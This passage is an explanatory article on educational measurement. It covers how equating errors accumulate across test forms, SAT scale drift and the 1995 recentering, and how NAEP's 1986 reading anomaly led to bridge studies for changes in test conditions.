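A calculation with the Tucker method, which predicts form scores from anchor scores, shows the size of the effect. Suppose this year's students average 2 points more than last year's when the same raters score both groups, all the standard deviations are equal, and last year's original and rescored totals correlate at 0.7. If the programme fits the conversion to this year's students, it predicts how they would have scored under the old raters, and their predicted advantage is only 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points. Their converted scores are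 then 0.6 points lower than if it had fitted the conversion to last year's students. Fitting it to last year's students is safer, because they are the only ones whose work both groups of raters have scored.

### Leaving the written answers out of the anchor

A programme can avoid rescoring by using only machine-scored anchor questions. This costs nothing extra and avoids the security risk of reusing essay questions, which students can remember and describe to next year's candidates. The method assumes that two groups of students differ by as much in their written answers as in their multiple-choice answers. If this year's students are better at multiple-choice questions but write no better than last year's, the programme will conclude that the essay question was harder or the raters stricter, and will mistakenly raise everyone's score.

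In the licensing test, the correlation between the two kinds of score was about 0.70 after allowing for measurement error, so they measured related but different skills. Among the middle 80% of candidates, equating through the multiple-choice questions differed from the yardstick by 0.34 to 0.50 points, compared with 0.68 to 0.98 for the method that used unrescored written answers. The multiple-choice method had large errors only for the weakest and strongest candidates. However, the conditions favored it, because the whole form was reused and all 80 multiple-choice questions could serve as the anchor. On an ordinary new form, the repeated multiple-choice questions provide at most 35% of the total score.

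Equating through multiple-choice questions alone does much worse when written answers make up most of the score. Kim, Walker and McHale (2010), as summarised by Liao and colleagues, studied a test on which multiple-choice questions provided only a third of the score. Using those questions alone produced about three times the error of equating with rescored written answers. It was no better than using written answers without rescoring, and both had errors of about 1.5 raw points.

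For tests between these extremes, Liao and colleagues cite two studies of the correlation needed to keep the error below half a point. In both, each kind of question provided half the score. Lee and colleagues (2012) put the minimum at 0.70 when the groups' anchor averages differed by 0.1 standard deviations. Wang (2013) found that 0.50 could be enough under similar conditions. A programme should therefore check the correlation on its own test, and will probably need a higher one when the groups are further apart in ability.

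A programme needs no anchor if it can rely on two groups being equally able, because any difference in their scores must then come from the questions and raters. Kim, Walker and McHale (2008), in *Comparisons Among Designs for Equating Constructed-Response Tests*, found that using equally able groups without an anchor led to about as much equating error as using a rescored written anchor. But few programmes can count on equal groups from one year to the next, since they cannot assign students to years at random.

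A fixed scoring engine could also do the rescoring in place of people, provided that it scores both years' responses equally well.

When rescoring shows that a question's scoring has changed too much, the programme can treat the question as new. Students still get credit for their answers, but the question gets a fresh difficulty estimate and no longer links the two years. This removes the question's bias from the link but puts more weight on the other anchors, which are usually machine-scored, so it relies on the same assumption about writing and multiple-choice skills. Donoghue and Sgammato reserve dropping the question from the test for the most extreme cases. This also removes it from students' scores, and a writing test with one essay would have no writing left to score.

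## How small equating errors build up, and the 1995 recentering of the SAT

The error from a single equating rarely matters. But a form's scores also carry the errors from every earlier equating, and over a long chain these can shift the reporting scale noticeably.

### Adding up the errors in a chain

Suppose Form 0 defines the scale and the programme links each later form to the one before it. Let *u*(*i*) be the error in link *i*, in points on the reporting scale. The accumulated error of Form *n* is:

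*e*(*n*) = *u*(1) + *u*(2) + … + *u*(*n*)

If the link errors are independent, average zero and have the same standard deviation *s*, their variances add up to *n* × *s*². Therefore:

standard deviation of *e*(*n*) = *s* × √*n*

If *s* is 2 points, the typical error is 4 points after four links and 10 points after 25. It is 10 rather than 50 because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

Errors in a constant direction do not cancel. If each link also adds a bias of *b* points, the bias after *n* links is *n* × *b*, and the typical total error is √(*n* × *s*² + *n*² × *b*²). With *s* = 2 and *b* = 0.5, the errors grow like this:

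| Links | Random error | Bias | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 8 | 8 | 11.3 |
| 25 | 10 | 12.5 | 16.0 |

The bias in any one link is only a quarter of the random error, so a check on that link would probably miss it. It could come from anchor questions that leak a little more every year, or from raters who mark the written anchor questions a little more strictly every year. The Tucker method could also cause it if students improve slightly each year, because the method underestimates a stronger group's advantage.

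Accumulated equating error has little effect on comparisons between neighbouring forms, which are only one link apart, but it matters much more for comparisons across decades and for averages. If a student's score has a measurement error of 30 points, 10 points of accumulated equating error raise the total error to only √(30² + 10²) = 31.6. In the average of a million students, measurement error almost vanishes, but the equating error remains in full. *Accumulative Equating Error after a Chain of Linear Equatings* (Guo, 2010) reports that even for individuals, accumulated equating error can become too large to ignore beside measurement error. Guo's formula updates the accumulated error after each link, using summary statistics that testing programmes already keep.

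Testing all year round makes the problem worse. Suppose a programme replaces one annual form with 12 monthly forms, divides the same students among them and links each form to the previous one. Each link then uses a twelfth of the students, so its sampling error is √12 times as large. Accumulating error over 12 links multiplies it by √12 again, so after a year the error from sampling students is 12 times as large as with one annual form.

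### Links to several earlier forms

The usual defence is to link each new form to several earlier ones and average the conversions. Take a programme that links every form to the two before it, with link errors *u* and *w*:

*e*(*n*) = ½ × [*e*(*n* − 1) + *u*] + ½ × [*e*(*n* − 2) + *w*]

Adding ½ × *e*(*n* − 1) to both sides gives:

*e*(*n*) + ½ × *e*(*n* − 1) = *e*(*n* − 1) + ½ × *e*(*n* − 2) + ½ × (*u* + *w*)

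The left side is the same combination as the first two terms on the right, one form later. So the combination takes one random step per form, and if *u* and *w* are independent, the step has a standard deviation of *s* ÷ √2, or 1.4 points. After 25 forms the combination has a standard deviation of about 7.1. Neighbouring forms have similar errors, so the combination is roughly 1.5 times *e*(*n*), and *e*(*n*) itself has a standard deviation of a little under 5 points. A single chain would have reached 10. For *k* earlier forms the approximate result is:

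standard deviation of *e*(*n*) ≈ *s* × √*n* ÷ [√*k* × (*k* + 1) ÷ 2]

With links to four earlier forms, the error after 25 forms is about 2 points. This optimistically assumes that link errors are independent and that a link to the fourth form back is as accurate as a link to the last one. Links that share students or anchor questions share some of their error. If the two link errors in the first example had a correlation of 0.5, the error after 25 forms would be nearly 6 points. Averaging also does little to reduce bias. If older anchor questions have leaked more, so that a link's bias grows with the number of forms it spans, the bias after 25 forms is 12.5 points however many links the programme averages.

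From 1994 to 2016, the SAT linked each new form to four old ones, as Moses reports. Using data from 44 SAT administrations, Guo, Liu and colleagues compared conversions built from single links with those the programme had used (*Multiple Linking in Equating and Random Scale Drift*, 2011). The single-link conversions moved further from the programme's as the number of equatings rose, which a random walk, the model behind the √*n* formula, could explain. However, they did not observe the equating error directly, and the conversions they used for comparison could have drifted too.

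Liu, Guo and Dorans (2014), in *A Comparison of Raw-to-Scale Conversion Consistency Between Single- and Multiple-Linking*, recommend multiple links whenever possible. In their study, linking to one old form produced the most drift, and linking to two or three gave more stable results.

In a newer simulation, *Equating Test Scores with Different Linkage Plans Using IRT Observed-Score Equating*, Wiberg compared four routes from a fourth test form back to the first under 39 sets of conditions. The direct link always had the smallest bias and the chain through every intermediate form the largest, so Wiberg recommends the simplest plan possible. This does not contradict the 2014 result, which is about the number of routes rather than their length, because none of Wiberg's four plans averaged several links. The derivation above supports using many short routes.

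Security limits how far a programme can follow either recommendation. Linking every form directly to the oldest one would stop the chain from growing, but would require reusing the same anchor questions every year until students knew them. Adding more links also exposes old questions more often.

### Giving an old form again

A programme can measure the accumulated error in its chain by equating two distant forms directly. The error cannot be measured from the chain alone, because the chain gives only one conversion for each form. If the chain converts a raw score of 60 on a new form to 500, but a direct link to a form from ten years earlier converts it to 486, the chain has drifted upward by 14 points, apart from the error in the direct link. The method assumes that the old questions have not become easier or harder.

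The SAT, which reports each section on a scale from 200 to 800, has the best-documented record of such checks. *The Stability of the SAT-Verbal Score Scale* (Stewart, 1966) found the verbal scale highly stable from 1953 to 1963. But a candidate who scored about 500 in 1963 might have been only as able as one who scored 465 to 480 in 1948, which suggests that scores for the same ability rose between 1948 and 1953.

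Modu and Stern (1975), in *The Stability of the SAT Score Scale*, linked forms from 1963 and 1966 directly to one from December 1973. They used the programme's own equating procedures but skipped the equatings in between. With the direct links, the 1973 candidates would have scored an average of 14 points lower in verbal and 17 points lower in mathematics. Modu and Stern could not explain the discrepancy.

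This drift matters because average SAT scores were falling at the time. From about 1963 to 1980, the reported average fell from about 475 to 425 in verbal and from about 500 to 470 in mathematics. If drift had raised verbal scores by 14 points and mathematics scores by 17 by 1973, and did not reverse afterwards, the declines on a constant scale were nearer 64 points in verbal and 47 in mathematics than the reported 50 and 30.

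Later checks had the advantage of giving old forms to new students. *A Scale Drift Study* (Liu, Curley and Low, 2009) gave forms from 1994 and 2001 to students in a 2005 administration. It found that between 1994 and 2001 the verbal scale had drifted upward and the mathematics scale downward, by similar amounts. Comparing verbal and mathematics trends over that period would therefore have produced an error of about twice the drift in either scale.

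In *The Stability of the Score Scales for the SAT Reasoning Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2012) compared a 2005 form with a new one, both given in 2010. The critical reading and mathematics scales had drifted upward by no more than 5 points on average, which accumulated random error could explain. The writing scale had drifted upward by 11 points, and they suspected a cause other than random error.

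A drift of 5 points is half of the smallest step on the SAT's reporting scale, which is too small to matter to an individual student but large for an average. Between 1980 and 1995 the verbal average stayed between 422 and 431, so a 5-point drift would have been more than half of that range.

Seven of the eight shifts in these studies were upward. If the shifts were independent and equally likely to go up or down, at least seven of eight would go the same way about 7% of the time. This is weak evidence of a small upward bias, and it is weaker still because shifts measured in the same study are probably not independent.

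### How the SAT averages left 500

Drift is unintended, and its size is unknown until someone measures it. In April 1995 the College Board, the association of schools and colleges that owns the SAT, deliberately changed the test's score scale, which it called recentering. This was a change of units, like switching from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The College Board announced it in advance and published tables for converting old scores to new ones.

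*The Recentering of SAT Scales and Its Effects on Score Distributions* (Dorans, 2002) describes the scale's history and the recentering method. Dorans was a statistician at ETS, which produced the SAT for the College Board. Until 1939 the programme set the average to 500 at every sitting, even though from 1938 there were two sittings a year, with groups of different ability. A reference group of 10,654 students, who sat the test in April 1941 and averaged about 500, defined the verbal scale used until 1995. ETS linked every later verbal form back to that sitting. The mathematics scale was set from the verbal scale in April 1942.

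The 1941 candidates were a select group, mostly applicants to prestigious eastern colleges. After the war, the GI Bill and new scholarships opened college to many more people, and the College Board grew from 44 member colleges to 350 by 1961. By 1951–52 the average was 476 in verbal and 494 in mathematics. Averages fell more steeply in the 1960s and 1970s, and students who graduated in 1990 averaged 424 in verbal and 476 in mathematics.

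A falling average may be accurate, so it isn't in itself a fault in a scale, but people still read SAT scores as if 500 were average. According to Diegmueller (1994), in *S.A.T. To Realign Scores for First Time in Half a Century*, the College Board was concerned that students who scored below 500 wrongly thought they were below average and unfit for college. Many also thought a 450 in verbal was equivalent to a 450 in mathematics.

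There was also a technical problem at the top of the scale. On many verbal forms, a perfect paper converted to only 760, 770 or 780, but the College Board's policy was to give every perfect paper 800, so omitting one question out of 85 could lower a student's score by 30 or 40 points. To hide the gap, ETS sometimes raised the scores just below the top too, which made scores above 700 less comparable between forms.

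### Building the new scale

The new reference group was 1,052,000 students who graduated in 1990 and had taken one of 35 editions of the test. ETS built the conversion in four steps, separately for verbal and mathematics:

1. It removed the adjustments at the ends of the old scale, so that a perfect paper kept the score its form's conversion gave it and weak papers could fall below 200.
2. It smoothed the distribution of scores, which was spiky because 35 forms with different conversions had contributed to it, and turned it into a continuous curve.
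3. It found the share of the reference group at or below each old score and converted that share to a position on a normal curve.
4. It stretched the normal curve to an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 110.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to one formula, in which *F*(*x*) is the share of the group at or below the old score *x*, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share to a number of standard deviations above the average:

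new score = 500 + 110 × Φ⁻¹[*F*(*x*)]

Five percent of the group scored above 620 on the old verbal scale. Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, so the new score is 500 + 181 = 681, or 680 after rounding.

The standard deviation of 110 was chosen for its effect on how many raw scores would reach 800, the top of the scale. With a standard deviation of 100, probably only one raw score per form would have reached 800, and none would have on a slightly easy form. With 120, three or more would have. With 110, about two would, which left some room for forms that came out easier than planned.

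### What happened to individual scores

Nobody's rank within a section changed, apart from ties that rounding made or broke. The scores themselves moved a long way:

| Position in the 1990 group | Old verbal | Old mathematics | New score, both sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 690 | 750 | 750 to 760 |
| Top 5% | 620 | 690 | 680 |
| Top 10% | 570 | 650 | 640 |
| Top 25% | 500 | 560 | 570 |
| Middle | 420 | 470 | 500 |
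| Bottom 25% | 340 | 380 | 420 to 430 |
| Bottom 10% | 280 | 310 | 360 |

Recentering raised almost every verbal score by 70 to 80 points. Mathematics scores rose by up to 50 points in the lower middle of the scale, hardly moved around 600, and fell by about 10 in the high 600s. A student with 570 in verbal and 650 in mathematics was in the top tenth in both, although the old scores made the student look much stronger in mathematics. After recentering, both scores were 640.

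The mathematics conversion is a curve, so schools could not use it to convert average scores. For example, two students with old scores of 240 and 380 average 310, which converts to 360, but their converted scores are 240 and 430, which average 335. The College Board's booklet of 13 conversion tables included separate tables for averages.

### The objections

Critics called the change a politically convenient inflation of scores, according to Diegmueller, and Dorans recalls often hearing the phrase "dumbing down the test." The questions had not become any easier, but a more serious criticism is that the new scale could hide an earlier decline in scores. Verbal scores had fallen by about 50 points since 1963, and the new scale raised the average by about 76. Anyone who compared the new average of 500 with the 1941 average of 500 would conclude that scores had not declined.

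The College Board answered that percentile ranks would stay the same and that the equivalence tables would keep the trend data unbroken. It also printed an R beside the new scores until 2001. This was a good answer for anyone who used the tables, because a new verbal score of 500 converted to 420 on the old scale and the decline was still visible. The drift that Modu and Stern measured had done more to hide the decline, because the public had no table to correct for it.

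The stronger complaint is that the College Board kept the 200 to 800 range. Good measurement practice is to give a scale new numbers when its meaning changes substantially, so that people don't confuse the old scale with the new one. Dorans concedes that keeping the familiar range was a compromise that some measurement specialists disliked, but argues that the confusion would soon pass while the benefits would last. That may be true for admissions officers, who use the scores every year, but it is less convincing for readers who come across an old score decades later without its R or its table.

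High scorers had a different reason to object, because the new scale made fewer distinctions among them. A score of 800 is now 2.7 standard deviations above the average, so about 3 students in 1,000 reach it. On the old verbal scale, those students would have scored anywhere from roughly 730 to 800. The top 1% of verbal candidates had 12 possible scores on the old scale, from 690 to 800, and five on the new one. But many of the old distinctions were spurious, because they came from stretching the top of each form to 800. About two raw scores per form reached 800 on the new scale, so the real loss was the distinction between a perfect paper and a nearly perfect one. That would matter only to a college choosing among the very best verbal candidates, and a single question is a poor basis for that choice.

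Pamela Zappardino, who directed the testing watchdog FairTest, objected that recentering was a "cosmetic change" that made women and minorities appear to score higher and left the test's biases in place. The figures partly support her objection. The average gap between men and women in mathematics shrank from 43 points to 38, but the standard deviation also shrank, from 123 to 110, so the gap remained 0.35 standard deviations. Recentering could not remove or create a bias because it did not change the order of students' scores.

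Recentering did not repair old drift. The new scale takes its meaning from the 1990 group, so errors from the 1940s to the 1970s no longer affect a comparison between 1990 and 2000. They still affect any comparison with earlier decades, because a conversion table passes on whatever error the old scores contained. New errors began to accumulate with the first new form. Haberman, Guo and colleagues (2008), in *Consistency of SAT I Reasoning Test Score Conversions*, found the conversions very stable from April 1995 to December 2003, except at the extremes. Average scores rose slightly over the period, more in mathematics than in verbal. If the drift that Liu, Curley and Low found in the forms from 1994 and 2001 applies here, the true improvement was larger than reported in mathematics and smaller than reported in verbal.

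Dorans expected the 1990 group to become outdated too, and thought that the scale should be monitored and repaired. The College Board set another new scale when it redesigned the SAT in 2016. *Scaling for the SAT Suite of Assessments* (Moses and Kim, 2017) describes that scale.

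## Changes in test conditions: the NAEP reading anomaly and bridge studies

In 1986 the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the survey that tracks what American students know, kept its reading scale but changed the conditions in which students took the test. Average scores fell so sharply that the survey's director called the results unbelievable. Equating could not correct for this because it assumes that test conditions stay constant, so NAEP used a bridge study, in which comparable groups take the old and the new version of a test at the same time.

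### How NAEP tests students

NAEP began testing in 1969, with samples that included 9-, 13- and 17-year-olds. It publishes results for the whole country and for large groups but gives no student a score. *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (Haertel, 2016) reports that its founders planned to publish the percentage of people who answered each question correctly, rather than average scores. But readers had trouble interpreting hundreds of separate percentages, and NAEP released and replaced some questions after each round, so a topic's average was based on a different set of questions each time. ETS introduced a reporting scale based on item response theory when it took over the survey in 1983.

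ETS also changed how it gave the test. In some subjects, a tape recording had read out the instructions and questions, which kept everyone at the same pace but meant a whole room had to take the same booklet. In the new design, ETS sorted the questions into blocks and put two or three blocks into each booklet, in many combinations and orders. Staff handed out the booklets in rotation, so neighbours got different ones and each question reached a random cross-section of students. ETS also kept giving the tape-recorded version to smaller groups, called bridge samples, to connect the new results with those of the 1970s.

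The new scale works only if a question is about equally hard wherever it appears. Suppose 60% of students answer a reading question correctly when it comes early in the booklet, but 54% do when it follows a block of mathematics. In the Rasch model, the question has become about 0.25 logits harder. If every reading question shifts by the same amount and the programme keeps using the earlier difficulties, its estimate of students' ability falls by 0.25 logits. On a scale with 40 points per logit, the average drops by 10 points even though the students read as well as before. The usual check on anchor questions does not detect a shift that they all share.

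### The fall in 1986

*The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) set out the changes planned for the next round. NAEP would define its age groups differently, test all three ages in a single spring period instead of at three points in the school year, and cover reading, mathematics, science and computer competence. The reading questions also moved to different places in the booklets, students had to answer more background questions, and the grades sampled alongside the age groups changed from 4, 8 and 12 to 3, 7 and 11.

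The average score for 17-year-olds fell by about as much as students normally gain in two years. The average for 9-year-olds fell by less, and the average for 13-year-olds rose slightly.

Rothman (1988), in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*, reported why NAEP's staff doubted these figures. Archie Lapointe, the survey's director, argued that if the falls were real, "the whole world would have recognized that we have a reading problem." Other test publishers and state officials had seen no similar drop. The 13-year-olds' reading scores and the results in other subjects looked normal, which would be odd if American schooling had suddenly got worse. NAEP postponed its report on reading trends and looked for a cause. Staff considered sampling, statistics, question types and even the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened on a testing day, but Lapointe said these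 were all "blind alleys."

### The search for a cause

ETS's own investigation, *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988), ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. It could not rule out that one or more of the design changes had lowered the scores, and it could not estimate their effect from existing NAEP data because NAEP had made all the changes at once, in the same year that scores fell.

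The Education Department meanwhile appointed an outside panel of 15 experts, chaired by Edward Haertel of Stanford University, to review the anomaly and the accuracy of NAEP's trends in general (Haertel, Forgione and colleagues, 1988, *Report of the Technical Review Panel on the 1986 Reading Anomaly*). According to *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988), a majority of the panel blamed changes in the test's design and administration. The majority noted that testing had taken place 22 days earlier than in 1984 and that students had faced more background questions. It also found that the gap between strong and weak students had widened considerably, which ETS had missed by focusing on averages. Changed conditions could have hurt weaker students most and pulled the average down.

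The panel also suspected that the 1984 average for 17-year-olds was too high. School reforms in 1983, such as tougher graduation requirements, may have led more weak students to drop out, and NAEP tested only those still at school. This might explain part of the fall at age 17, but it can't explain the fall at age 9, because children that young don't drop out.

Jeanne Chall, who directed Harvard's reading laboratory, dissented. She argued that the declines were real and came from changes in teaching, such as the move away from phonics in the early grades, which would have hurt low-achieving 9-year-olds in particular. This would also explain the wider spread of scores. The majority replied that curricula do not change that fast. The students' ages support the majority. The 17-year-olds of 1984 and 1986 started school only two years apart, in the early to mid-1970s, so early reading lessons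 would have had to get much worse very suddenly to explain the difference in their scores. Scores should also have declined among the 13-year-olds, who started school a few years later.

To help settle the argument, NAEP gave both the 1984 and 1986 versions of the reading assessment to samples of students in 1988. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) presents the analysis, and *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reports its conclusions. Reading performance had declined slightly between 1984 and 1986 at all three ages, and by 1988 it had returned to its 1984 level. Scores probably fell steeply in the original 1986 results because NAEP had asked the 1984 questions in a different context.

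The change of design explained most of the fall, but a slight decline remained. Nobody managed to separate the effects of the individual changes. Zwick (1992) attributes the drop "in part" to changes such as the order of the questions, and Haertel (2016) thought that the reasons might never be fully understood. The remaining decline may be leftover error, since a real dip at three ages, followed by a full recovery within two years, would be unusual. For the 13-year-olds, the analysis turned an apparent rise into a slight fall, which suggests that the new conditions had helped them while hurting the other two groups. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues described the results as "not fully understood", and NAEP left 1986 out of its published reading trend.

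Their report ended with the maxim "When measuring change, do not change the measure," which specialists still repeat. They also recommended that NAEP use new questions to measure long-range trends only after the questions had appeared in two consecutive rounds. Under its new contract, ETS already had to test any new design experimentally before adopting it.

### How a bridge study works

A bridge study measures the effect of changing a test by removing every other difference between two groups. The programme draws two random samples from the same population in the same year, gives one the old version and the other the new version, and subtracts:

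effect of the change = average on the new version − average on the old version

Random assignment matters because schools would not choose between the versions at random. If the new version ran on tablets, for instance, schools whose students already used tablets every day might be more likely to volunteer for it.

An example with invented numbers shows how a bridge in 1988 could throw light on a fall in 1986:

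| Year | Average on the 1984 version | Average on the 1986 version |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 290 | not given |
| 1986 | not given | 280 |
| 1988 | 290 | 282 |

The reported average fell by 10 points between 1984 and 1986, to 280. In 1988, students who took the 1986 version scored 8 points lower than equivalent students who took the 1984 version. Adding those 8 points back to the 1986 average gives 288. On this estimate, reading scores fell by only 2 points between 1984 and 1986 and recovered by 1988. The calculation assumes that the change of version had the same effect in 1986 as in 1988.

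The estimate is less exact than it looks. Suppose 2,000 students took each version in 1988 and their scores had a standard deviation of 40. Students in the same school resemble one another, so testing them in groups gives less information than testing the same number of scattered individuals. If this doubles the variance, the standard error of the effect is:

√[2 × 2 × 40² ÷ 2,000] = 1.8 points

The 95% margin is about 3.5 points, so the true change in reading could be anything from a fall of 5.5 points to a rise of 1.5, even before counting the sampling error in the 1984 and 1986 averages. The study shows that most of the fall came from the new design, but it can't show whether there was also a real decline. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 25,000 students per version.

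If a bridge study finds an effect too small to matter, NAEP continues its trend line. If the effect is larger but similar for everyone, NAEP usually corrects for it in the conversion to the reporting scale and continues the same line. Haertel points out that bridge samples are typically smaller than the main samples, sometimes much smaller, so each correction adds error, which builds up as it does in a chain of equatings. This error matters most in subjects where scores change slowly, such as reading. The average grade 4 reading score rose by only four points between 1992 and 2019, according to Shepard's *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022).

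### When the change affects some students more than others

In 2004 NAEP modernised the version of the test that it had kept almost unchanged since the 1980s. It ended the tape-recorded pacing, dropped "I don't know" from the answer options, and gave each student questions in only one subject. It also began to offer accommodations, meaning adjusted conditions for students with disabilities and those still learning English. Some students took the test under the old procedures and others under the new ones, and Haertel reports the results for 9-year-olds in reading:

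| Position in the distribution | Old procedures | New procedures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 264 | 263 | −1 |
| Average | 219 | 216 | −3 |
| 10th percentile | 169 | 162 | −7 |

Because of the accommodations, NAEP excluded fewer students with disabilities, which mostly affected the lower end of the distribution. Adding 3 points to every new score would have restored the average, but the 90th percentile would have been 2 points higher than before and the 10th percentile 4 points lower. The gap between them would still have been 101 points instead of 95, and it would have looked as if inequality had grown.

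A programme could instead correct each group separately. This is easier to defend in a survey than in an examination, because surveys of this type report only group results, as *Educational Measurement* (2026) notes of the international studies. In an examination, two students with identical answers would get different scores because they belonged to different groups. Even a survey needs a large bridge sample for every group it corrects, and the corrections may conflict because each student belongs to several groups.

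NAEP published both sets of results for 2004, so readers can compare earlier years with the old-procedure result and later years with the new-procedure one. Publishing both is the most honest approach when the effect is uneven. However, a reader who wants a single figure for the change from 1999 to 2008 has to add the gain up to 2004 under the old procedure to the gain after 2004 under the new one, and the two gains cover slightly different populations.

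### When the questions change as well

Test conditions often change together with content. NAEP's frameworks, which set out what each subject's test should cover, need updating as school curricula change. For these cases, Shepard describes a bridge with three randomly equivalent groups. One takes the old test, one takes the new test, and the third takes a mixture of the two, which lets analysts place all the questions on one scale and see how the two tests relate.

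They then compare the difficulty and reliability of the old and new questions and how many students leave them blank, and check whether both tests give similar averages for the main student groups. They also estimate each question's parameters twice, once with the old and new questions together and once separately, to see whether the estimates agree.

In almost every NAEP bridge study, these checks have led to the conclusion that the tests were similar enough to keep the trend. Perhaps NAEP ran bridges only where the changes were modest, since panels of subject experts usually compare the questions first. But Shepard suspects that the method is not sensitive enough. A new test usually contains many of the old questions, and students who do well on one version generally do well on the other, so the two look alike even if they measure somewhat different skills. A new skill also won't show up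 clearly until schools have taught it to enough students. Beaton and Chromy (2010) found that NAEP's old and new mathematics tests, set equal at the start, drifted apart over time, which a bridge in the first year could not have detected.

The weight given to each topic can matter more than the choice of questions. Dogan (2019), whose results Shepard reports, recalculated NAEP mathematics results for nine large school districts using the weights in their states' own tests. In grade 4, those tests gave 54% to 73% of the weight to number skills, compared with 40% in NAEP. The median difference from the reported score was 0.5 points in 2013, 2.2 in 2015 and 2.3 in 2019. A difference of two points is enough to reverse a conclusion about a reform. Song and colleagues (2019) estimated that the new state standards had lowered grade 4 scores by about 1.5 points, although the two studies covered different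 sets of places, so their figures aren't directly comparable. As far as Shepard knows, bridge studies have always used the same weights for the old and new versions, so they could not have detected this effect.

### From paper to screen

The largest recent change in test conditions is the move from paper to computers. Haertel described NAEP's plan for 2017, in which students would take the main reading and mathematics tests on tablets with keyboards while smaller samples took paper versions. Staff would adjust for any difference between the two versions when they scaled the digital questions. The board had resolved in 2015 to continue the trend lines if it could, and the published averages continue without a break through 2017 and 2019.

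Two large international surveys faced the same problem when they moved from paper to computers. PISA, which tests 15-year-olds, switched in most countries in 2015. It first measured the effect in a trial that randomly assigned students in the same schools to paper or computer. TIMSS, which tests mathematics and science in grades 4 and 8, switched in about half of its countries in 2019. Those with earlier results to compare also gave paper questions to an additional sample of students.

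Giving both versions in the main survey, as NAEP and TIMSS did, measures the effect on the students whose results need correcting. A trial in an earlier year puts less burden on the main survey, but it assumes that the effect stays the same. A correction based on students pooled from many countries also assumes that the effect is the same everywhere. Suppose testing on screen lowers scores by 10 points on average, but by 20 points in a country where few students have used a computer for schoolwork. A correction of 10 points leaves that country's scores 10 points too low, and its government will read this as a decline. In TIMSS 2019, some countries tested on paper and others on screen, so any error in the correction would affect comparisons between countries as well as over time.

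In the studies that Moses reports, students found the digital versions harder. A programme that switches without a bridge is therefore likely to report a false decline, and may later report a false recovery as students get used to the screen. That recovery would be hard to recognise as false even with a bridge, because a bridge measures the effect only once. Repeating the paper sample a few years later would show whether the effect had shrunk.

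*Educational Measurement* reports that many tests, especially outside the United States, have yet to move from paper to screen, although California had shown by 2019 that it could test more than 670,000 students on screen in a single day. Chalkbeat's *NYC’s unexplained test score swings prompt experts to question reading results* (2026) describes a dispute in New York, where reading scores in some grades rose dramatically in 2025 and then dropped in 2026. Some teachers and families wondered whether the move to computers was responsible, and others pointed to a controversial new reading curriculum. EdTrust-New York, an advocacy group, called for an independent audit because officials had "never adequately investigated or explained" the earlier gains. Nearly the same rival explanations divided Chall from the rest of the panel in 1988. Separating them requires a comparison that holds the students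 constant while the test conditions vary, and a programme has to plan it while the paper test is still in use.

### Keeping an old test running alongside

Since the anomaly, NAEP's main precaution has been to run two assessments. The main assessment can change as curricula and technology do. The long-term trend assessment stays as close as possible to the tests of the 1980s, and its results go back to the first reading test in 1970–71. It samples students by age, while the main assessment samples them by grade. The two have had separate scales since NAEP rewrote the main mathematics and reading tests in the early 1990s.

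A separate test of this kind preserves comparisons that a single change to the main test could ruin, and it reduces the pressure to keep the main test the same. But a fixed test goes out of date. Kolen, in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, recalls a science question about acid rain that NAEP used from 1978 to 1988. It became easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because students had learned more science. NAEP suspended the science part of the long-term trend in 2004, largely because much of its content was seriously out of date. Haertel suggests that using the same test forms for years may have weakened NAEP's ability to measure change.

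The test itself also changed, although officials have described it as the same exact test for over 30 years. Haertel shows that NAEP's lists of objectives changed with every round in the 1970s. The content settled only when ETS built the scales from the old questions that had survived. The number of questions linking one round to the next also varied, from 53 to 87 for 17-year-olds in reading during the 1980s.

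The long-term trend and main assessments also produced different estimates of the gap between boys and girls. Kolen compared the 1996 science gaps, measured in units of half the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Among 13-year-olds in the long-term trend assessment, the median boy scored 0.34 units above the median girl. In grade 8 of the main assessment, the gap was 0.13 units. This may be partly because the long-term trend assessment relied more on multiple-choice questions. A government tracking whether girls were catching up would need to use the same assessment throughout.

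Kolen described four options for NAEP: keep the current arrangement, update the long-term trend assessment in small steps, drop it and measure trends with the main assessment, or drop it and run old and new versions of the main assessment side by side for some years after each major revision. Kolen thought the second and fourth were the most promising. Running old and new versions side by side would require NAEP to link tests that differ substantially, which takes strong statistical assumptions and a long research programme that might fail. Updating the long-term trend assessment in small steps needs only ordinary equating, but NAEP would have to pay for two assessments.

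NAEP's 2004 revision was close to the second option, since it replaced old questions with new ones meant to measure the same skills and linked the two with a bridge study. Funding remained a problem, and NAEP postponed the round planned for 2016, first to 2020 and then to 2024. The assessment continued, however, and LA School Report describes a later round in which 9-year-olds did better than in 2022, with boys gaining 7 points in reading and girls only 1.

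### Breaking the trend line

The alternative is to say that the new results are not comparable with the old ones and start a new trend line. NAEP did this for the main mathematics and reading assessments of the early 1990s, for grade 12 mathematics in 2005 and for science in 2009, each time after the board had deliberately changed what the test measured. Shepard argues that the decision should rest mainly on what the framework's designers meant to change, because a statistical comparison may come too early to detect the difference.

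A new trend line can show progress that the old one misses. After 1990, students improved more on the new mathematics test, which required more reasoning, than on the long-term trend test. Shepard argues that a single combined test would have blurred which states were making progress on the new goals, because the relationship between old and new skills differs from state to state, though such a test might still have shown a smaller overall improvement. When a new line replaces the old one, nobody can tell whether students improved across the break, which governments may find convenient when results are poor.

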